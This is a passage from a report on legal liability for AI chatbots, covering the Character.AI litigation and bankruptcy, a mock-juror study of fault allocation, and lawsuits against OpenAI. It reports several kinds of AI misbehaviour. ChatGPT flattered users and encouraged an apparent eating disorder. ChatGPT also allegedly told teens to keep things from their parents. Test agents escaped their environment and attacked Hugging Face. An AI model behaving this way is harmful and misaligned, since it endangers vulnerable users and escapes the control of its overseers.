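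Conway applied the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about both. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed Setzer, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

The distinction between design and content is easy to draw for the missing age checks, which can be described without quoting a conversation. It is harder to draw for the human mannerisms, since "Uhm" is both a design choice and a word in the conversation. Lyft's app could have distracted a driver whatever it displayed, but nobody alleges that Character.AI would have harmed Setzer if its characters had only helped him with algebra. At a trial, the company could have argued that the design-defect claims were really complaints about what the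 characters said.

### The free-speech defence

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an American Enterprise Institute commentary, Character.AI cited a long line of decisions dismissing claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

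Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had relied on analogies with video-game characters and social media but, in her view, had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

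The free-speech group FIRE called this analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force, because Conway had just accepted that the right in question belonged to the users, and a user can get ideas from a text whether or not a person wrote it. Still, a ruling that the output was speech would not necessarily have ended the case, because a court can require an app to check ages without objecting to anything its characters say.

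### Which claims survived

| Claim | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Dangerous design and no adequate warning | Survived for defects in the app itself |
| Negligence | The company released an app with foreseeable risks | Survived |
| Negligence per se | The company broke a Florida statute that protects minors from sexual conduct online | Survived |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Characters claimed to be real people | Survived |
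| Unjust enrichment | The defendants kept subscription fees and Setzer's data | Survived |
| Wrongful death | The defendants' wrongs caused the death | Survived |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Fell |

The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty of care. Florida law does not usually make anyone liable for another person's suicide unless they had custody or control of that person, and Garcia conceded that nobody at the company did. Conway relied on a broader rule, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Garcia's claim for emotional distress failed because the alleged conduct involved no physical contact and was directed at her son, not at her.

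### Google and the founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google before founding Character Technologies. According to Garcia, they wanted Google to release a chatbot model called LaMDA in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November. Google later supplied the startup with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehire both men.

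Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app, but Conway let Garcia sue the company on two theories. One treated Google as the maker of a component, like a company that supplies brakes to a carmaker. Such a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it was substantially involved in building the component into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services.

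Garcia's other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. She alleged that Google had this knowledge largely because its own researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. This gives companies an incentive not to study such risks, since her claim would have been harder to make against a company that had never done so. That would be a poor reason to stop the research, because a company that ignores an obvious danger can still be negligent.

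Conway did not decide whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders, who were not based there. Garcia argued that they had controlled the company so completely that the court should not treat it as legally separate from them. Conway gave her time to look for evidence and let the founders renew their objection to jurisdiction after 90 days. Garcia also alleged that the Google deal had left behind "a shell of a company", a claim that looks more important since the bankruptcy.

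### What the ruling left undecided

Conway's ruling, like Tse's order on the Claude Max advertisements, decided only whether the claims could go forward. She did not find that the app was defective, that it caused Setzer's death or that Google knew of any danger. She left the defendants free to raise the First Amendment again with better arguments.

A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but it can encourage people to sue. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that this ruling would do so and warned that early wins like it might give plaintiffs false hope.

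### Safety changes without a court order

Character Technologies made its main safety changes while it was under pressure from the press, regulators and families who were suing it.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and *The New York Times* reports on her son's death. The company announces suicide-prevention messages and clearer reminders that characters are not real. |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue. The company announces a separate model for users under 18. |
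| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed. |
| September 2025 | More families sue, and two mothers testify in the Senate. |
| October and November 2025 | The company announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s, and does so. |
| January 2026 | The company and Google settle with several families. |
| October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy. |

Neither Conway's ruling nor any other court order required these changes, and the company banned open-ended chats for minors about two months before the settlements. The lawsuits may still have influenced the company, since each new one increased what it might have to pay. Nobody can separate the effect of that threat from the effect of bad publicity, because Garcia's lawsuit and the first major newspaper report appeared within a day of each other.

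Public criticism and legal action also reinforced each other later. At the Senate hearing in September 2025, Garcia (2025) objected that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Doe (2025), the mother of a surviving boy, told the senators that her son was in residential treatment and needed constant monitoring to keep him alive. She said Garcia had given her the courage to go to court. Families have since made similar claims against OpenAI.

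Character.AI's most important safeguard, ending minors' access to open-ended chats, was among its last. It came about 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Earlier measures, such as reminders that a character is not a person, did not remove the central risk, because a teenager can know that he is talking to software and still become attached to it.

### A settlement with no public price

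Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company had settled multiple lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. The parties have not made the terms public, so outsiders do not know how much the families received or how Google and Character Technologies shared the cost.

Unlike the class settlement with Apple, these settlements covered only the families' own claims, and the parties could agree to keep the terms private. A grieving family may prefer privacy, and settling spares them a trial about their child's mental health. But other parents learned nothing from the settlements about what the company's staff had known. The cases also ended without a ruling on whether the app was defective or whether its output was speech.

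### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

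Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that by the company's own account its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Figures from the court papers, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeated from the same outlet, support this. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

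### How a valid claim can go unpaid

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with claims must submit them in the bankruptcy case and wait for a share of whatever money there is. American law broadly pays them in this order:

1. Secured creditors, whose loans are backed by particular assets, are paid from the value of those assets.
2. The lawyers, bankers and others who work on the bankruptcy come next.
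3. Certain priority debts follow, including some recent wages and taxes.
4. General unsecured creditors share what is left. They include most suppliers and most people with injury claims.
5. Shareholders get anything that remains, which is usually nothing.

Suppose a bankrupt AI company's assets sell for $45 million. It owes $12 million to secured lenders, $8 million in bankruptcy costs and $1 million in priority debts. That leaves $24 million for unsecured creditors with claims of $60 million, so each gets 40 cents on the dollar. If a jury had awarded a family $5 million for a child's death, the family would receive $2 million. Insurance might cover some of the shortfall if the company had a policy that applied to this kind of harm.

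A family that received its whole settlement long before the bankruptcy filing would normally keep it, while a family still owed money would usually join the unsecured creditors. The date of payment therefore matters as much as the amount when the defendant is a startup that loses money every month.

The sale of Character.AI may raise about as much as the one in the example. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a newly formed company, won the December auction for the app, its models and its brand. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the bid as over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's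 intellectual property. Both deals need the court's approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer generally gets the app without liability for what happened under the previous owner, and people with old claims must seek payment from the sale proceeds. The app can survive and even prosper while the people it allegedly harmed receive only part of what they are owed. The buyer has said it will maintain the existing safety standards, but no judgment in Garcia's case requires it to.

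Some people may not realise that they have a claim to submit. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, reported that the company proposed to notify users through blog posts and links in the app instead of by letter. This would save a lot of money, since most users are owed nothing, but a parent who deleted the app from a child's phone a year ago is unlikely to see the blog posts or the links.

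### The objection to selling users' chats

Users had confided in the app's characters, and the company wanted to include their chat histories in the sale. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia later set nine conditions for handling the data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract included none of them.

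In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. At the time, the company was trying to keep secret who was behind Smirks and Pangs. The judge let the bid go forward only on the condition that the company name the backer, and Harrison Dupré reported that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

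The company says it is not selling data to a data buyer. Chats will move with the app so that adults can keep using their accounts, but under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the new owner. Excluding them is a substantial concession, but it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. One of Garcia's complaints was that the app did not confirm ages.

The attorneys general were protecting users, whose interests can conflict with those of the creditors. A buyer will usually pay less for an app if it has to delete chats or ask every user for permission to keep them. In the example above, a condition that cut the price by $6 million would reduce the unsecured creditors' share from 40 to 30 cents on the dollar, and the bereaved family would lose $500,000. The condition could still be justified, since users never agreed to have their private chats sold to pay the company's debts,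 but people the company had injured would bear some of the cost.

### When another defendant can pay

A claimant can avoid much of this problem if a solvent company is also liable. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole award from any liable defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so she can collect only that share from the solvent company.

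Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million and puts 70% of the fault on a bankrupt chatbot company and 30% on a rich supplier. Under proportionate liability, the supplier pays $3 million. If the bankrupt company pays its creditors 40 cents on the dollar, the family collects $2.8 million of the remaining $7 million, for a total of $5.8 million. Under joint and several liability, the supplier pays the full $10 million and then has to try to recover the bankrupt company's share. Florida has mostly used proportionate liability since 2006, so even with Google as a defendant, Garcia might not have been paid in full after a trial.

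### How mock jurors divide the fault

These rules make the jury's percentages very important. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people set them when an AI system contributes to harm. They recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to judge two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data.

The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last round, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could revise those percentages. The researchers did not treat developers as a separate party because they expected developers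 and deployers to settle their shares by contract.

Of the 190 participants in the main analysis of the first round, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. In effect, they accepted a version of the idea that Rivers had rejected in Moffatt's case, that a chatbot can be responsible for its own actions. Where this blame went in the second round matters for victims. Three participants who had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript reassigned the blame in very different ways.

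| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved all of the AI's share to the deployer. The second raised everyone's share roughly in proportion. The third gave the deployer less fault than before and more than doubled the victim's share.

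On a loss of $100,000, the third participant's revision would cut the victim's award from $90,000 to $75,000. If the user had no money, the victim would collect only the deployer's $30,000 share under proportionate liability, but could collect the full $75,000 from the deployer under joint and several liability.

Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage". They found it in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system (73%), counting every case in which the deployer did not absorb all of the AI's share. If a proportional increase for everyone is acceptable, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The higher figure is appropriate if a company should answer for its AI system as it would for an employee. The lower one is better evidence that people actively shifted blame away from the deployer, because it excludes those who only scaled up their earlier answers.

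Participants also sometimes put much of the blame on victims for their own carelessness. In the lost-data case, one participant noted that the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants assigned this victim an average of 41% of the fault in the second round. A jury might react similarly to a translator who had no backup of her book.

### The proposal for joint and several liability

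Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care and so contributes to an indivisible harm, one that can't be split into separately caused parts. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise prefer proportionate liability, make similar exceptions for some environmental harms. The EU's new product liability rules also let a victim recover the full damage from any one of several liable companies.

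The experiment gives some reassurance that jurors would not invent a little fault for a rich company to make it pay everyone's share. Telling participants about joint and several liability raised the proportion who found the deployer at least 1% at fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5). The four rules tested, including versions with higher thresholds, together produced a small shift of 3.9 points in the victim's favour. However, the participants worked alone and online, while real jurors hear lawyers argue for days and then deliberate together, so the effect could well be different.

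The proposal would not help a victim who was herself assigned the AI's share of the blame, as happened in 23 of the 97 judgments. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that the extra liability could slow smaller AI companies, but they think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

Bankruptcy is another problem for the proposal, which seems to assume that the deployer can pay and the user cannot. Character Technologies was a deployer that ran out of money. A small business that carelessly used such a company's chatbot could owe a victim the entire award, even if a jury found the business only 5% at fault. A supplier like Google might escape the rule, because Garcia accused Google of helping to build Character.AI, not of deploying or using it. To help families in her position, lawmakers would have to extend joint and several liability to companies that supply essential parts of an AI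 system.

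## ChatGPT: from a withdrawn update to lawsuits by nine states

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. It did so within a week, after public complaints. Later disputes have lasted much longer. Dozens of users and bereaved families have sued OpenAI, and by 14 October 2026 nine states had also sued. Texas, California and Oregon followed within five weeks. Florida's lawyers put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so it is much more likely than Character Technologies to be able to pay what it owes, but the plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that it owes anything.

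### Five days of flattery

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI began releasing a new version of its underlying model, GPT-4o, on Thursday 24 April. The release finished the next day. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user objected that the model was calling people brilliant, visionary and even divine, and that "There's no accountability". Some of the flattery was dangerous. When one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT replied with aphorisms praising hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

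By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours and ended about four days after the update had reached everyone.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called this "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published anything, since several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was far more detailed.

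In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this addition, together with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

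An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply about a bad business plan scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. The honest reply wins by 7.1 to 6.2 if users' votes make up 30% of the total score, but the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.5 if they make up half.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' concerns, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

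### What the rollback left unresolved

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if its metrics looked good. Users had no way to enforce these promises, just as they could not enforce Anthropic's after the Claude Code postmortem. The rollback did not compensate anyone, though most users would have had little to claim, because many paid nothing and the fault lasted only days.

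The earlier version of GPT-4o that the rollback restored also had problems. For three weeks in May 2025, after the rollback, Allan Brooks, a Canadian who later sued, talked to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory that he came to believe was revolutionary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of exchanges and flattered him in 91%, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

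In its second explanation, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Many of the later lawsuits concern this kind of use.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his death. Their claims included strict liability for a design defect and failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. They sought damages and an injunction requiring age checks and parental controls. In October 2025 they added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide, so they were now accusing the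 company of intentional misconduct as well as negligence.

Adam Raine died two weeks before the flattering update came out, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents have to show that the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered normal was already defective.

OpenAI answered the parents' lawsuit in November 2025. On causation, it said that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Under California law, the parents need to prove only that the product was a substantial factor in his death, which allows for other causes. Both sides' accounts of the chats could be true. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a chatbot might recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers later.

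OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. This looks like its weakest defence. In California, misuse generally clears a manufacturer only if it was too extraordinary to foresee, and OpenAI wrote in its second explanation that it tests its models' answers to questions about suicide before release. A 16-year-old can also usually cancel a contract. A jury might still assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the award.

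OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The obvious reply is that ChatGPT's sentences come from OpenAI's own system.

### Did OpenAI owe anyone a duty?

OpenAI has made its argument about duty most directly in another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which a gunman killed two people. The widow of one victim sued the company in federal court in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

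Courts are usually cautious about holding one person responsible for another's crime, especially when the victim was a stranger to the defendant. This helps OpenAI less against the Raines, whose son was using the product, than against the widow. Her lawyers can cite more than 200 exchanges between the gunman and ChatGPT, but would have to show that someone at OpenAI knew or should have known what the exchanges contained.

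Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will hold AI makers strictly liable if judges consider AI socially useful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he says plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is harder to prove while the industry has few settled standards of care. The plaintiffs have a promising allegation about testing. Florida's lawyers say OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to about a week to launch it in May 2024, one day before a Google announcement.

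### Thirty-three lawsuits in one proceeding

In November 2025 two groups of lawyers filed seven more suits in California, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Many of the California cases, including the Raines', are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

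Coordination puts similar lawsuits from different California courts before one judge. Plaintiffs can share evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, and the judge can decide common legal questions once. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate lawsuit and must prove how ChatGPT affected the user in that case. Separate lawsuits seem right here because one user may have been ill for years and another not at all.

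Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three further cases in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father says that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation caused psychosis, from which they are recovering. The claims include product liability, invasion of privacy, manslaughter and encouraging suicide. Private plaintiffs cannot prosecute the last two, which are crimes, so their lawyers will have to persuade the judge that breaking those criminal laws supports a claim for damages.

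The proceeding covered 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's liability is still undecided, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Florida goes first

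On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts.

| Counts | Claim | Main allegation | What Florida wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Unfair and unconscionable practices | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, warnings or age checks | Civil penalties, an injunction, damages, restitution |
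| 3 | Deceptive practices | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither | The same |
| 4 | Unfair use of children's data | OpenAI collected data from under-13s without parental consent | The same |
| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI took too little care | Damages |
| 7 and 8 | Strict liability | ChatGPT had a design defect and lacked warnings | Damages |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | Damages |
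| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harmed public health and safety | Money and an order to end the harm |

The first four counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer-protection statute that predates chatbots. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law exempts AI. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting.

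### Why a state need not prove one person's injury

Garcia had to show that Character.AI caused her son's death. Florida has to prove much less for its main consumer-protection claims. Its statute authorises the attorney general to sue in the public interest and defines a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead" a consumer who acts reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Because the act only has to be likely to mislead, the state can win by proving what OpenAI told the public and why it was misleading, without finding a parent who read the statement, believed it and lost something as a result.

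Injunctions and civil penalties do not depend on any one victim's loss. But to win damages for negligence or a defective product, Florida has to prove harm and causation, much as a family would. The state could therefore win penalties for deception even if it fails to prove that ChatGPT caused any deaths.

The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $500,000 if the court counted 50 misleading advertisements, but $10 billion if it counted each of a million Florida users. Florida has not yet committed to a number.

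State lawyers can also demand documents before they sue, whereas a family normally has to wait for discovery.

### How a safety statement becomes evidence

Florida relies heavily on OpenAI's own marketing. The company wrote on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and it describes safety as core to its mission. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket. A plaintiff can use a defendant's own statements as evidence despite the hearsay rule, which often excludes second-hand statements.

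A statement of this kind is the representation that the law requires. The company's decision to advertise safety also suggests that safety matters to buyers. If OpenAI's staff knew of dangers when the company published the statement, their knowledge supports the allegation that the deception was wilful. To show what staff knew, Florida's lawyers cite former employees who say that the company put speed ahead of safety.

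Some of these statements are much better evidence than others. A mission statement is close to sales talk, and few parents would read it as a promise about a particular product. The sentence about teenagers is more specific, though "helps keep" is a weaker promise than "keeps". Florida also objects that the advertisements do not mention ChatGPT's errors. OpenAI displays a notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes, so a court may have to decide whether that notice corrects an advertisement seen elsewhere. Tse faced a similar question over Anthropic's help page.

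Lawyers also have to match each statement to the right product and date. The Florida Attorney General links Raine's death to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update released after he died.

OpenAI's candour about the rollback may have given its opponents evidence to use against it. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the defendant was careless, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. That protection often does not cover a company's published account of what went wrong. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised OpenAI to restore the old model without publishing the second explanation, and the public would then have learned nothing about the testers.

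### Children's data

Florida's fourth count relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA applies to online services aimed at children under 13 and other services that actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. These services must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13, that a child can register with a false date of birth, and that OpenAI collects data from people who chat without an account.

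Florida argues that violating COPPA, a federal law, is an unfair practice under Florida law, and it disclaims any federal claim. This helps keep the case in a Florida court and lets the state seek its own penalties. The hard part will be proving that OpenAI had actual knowledge of a user's age. Knowing that some children lie about their age is different from knowing that a particular user is ten, and OpenAI will probably argue this.

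Families are pursuing the same complaint. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court in California over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

### Eight more states, then three

The next day Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states have the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states say it kept up a false appearance of safety through its non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned; a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which it did not fulfil; and app-store ratings that presented ChatGPT as suitable from age 12 or 13.

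The states' examples of harm include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). All eight states use consumer-protection statutes, but Montana also relies on its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

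The states want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some also want a court to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models until the company can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge can order a company to stop making untrue claims in its advertisements, but would struggle to decide when a model's values are good enough.

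This strategy has a recent precedent. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that the OpenAI coalition is much smaller and that all of its attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

Public enforcers have their own interests, which is a drawback of relying on them. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reported that Texas's attorney general sued on 23 October while running for the US Senate with backing from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Those interests are a reason to wait for the evidence, though they do not make the allegations false. Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, reported Oregon's suit on 17 November. Oregon's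 attorney general is a Democrat, which makes the group of states less politically one-sided.

California's suit, also filed in November, concerns a different kind of failure, one that can put people at risk even if they have never used ChatGPT. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which lets a state act against a danger to the community at large.

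### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told reporters in October that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards launched in August 2026. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The company added that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are relevant to the claim that ChatGPT is addictive in general, but they provide little information about the users at the centre of the lawsuits. If 98% of teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

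The new protections answer the demand for an injunction better than the demand for penalties. A judge may see less need to order a change that OpenAI has already made, but the parental controls it introduced in September 2025 do not affect whether an earlier safety claim was true. OpenAI also introduced them a month after the Raines sued, so the threat of liability may have hastened them.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

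The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Under its test for deception, which is close to Florida's, a statement or omission must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it, so to prove its case it may only have to show that the company never tested the claim.

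The FTC used this approach against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The agency alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. Under an order that became final in February 2025, the company agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performed as well as a professional unless it had proof. If the FTC took the same approach to OpenAI, it would start by asking what evidence the company had that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe.

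The FTC's order covers the whole country, but the agency has less power than a state to seek penalties. It usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive statement, only for breaking an existing order or a specific rule, whereas Florida can ask for $10,000 per violation straight away. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the FTC's main way of winning refunds in court.

The FTC can also reverse its own orders. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could generate detailed customer reviews from very little input. In December 2024 the commission barred the company from offering any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, objecting to penalizing a company because customers might misuse its tool. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman the following month. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included a review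 of FTC orders that burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a breach of the law.

Under the policy behind the reversal, the FTC will still pursue companies that lie about what their AI can do, but will not condemn a tool merely because someone could misuse it. The DoNotPay order, which the agency finalised under Ferguson, fits that policy. In September 2025, as part of an inquiry into chatbots and children, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to describe their safety measures. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

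The federal policy could also influence the state cases. Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretation of the federal ban. OpenAI's lawyers could cite the Rytr reversal against the allegation that ChatGPT is an unfair product because a gunman used it. The reversal would help them much less with the sentence about keeping teenagers safe by default.

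## False statements about people who are not customers: the defamation cases

Most people in the earlier cases had bought or used the AI product, or had lost a relative who did. An AI system can also harm someone who has never used it, by generating a false statement about them that others read. That person has no contract with the company and no subscription to cancel. Bad publicity gives them little leverage, because the company's customers lose nothing when the falsehood concerns a stranger.

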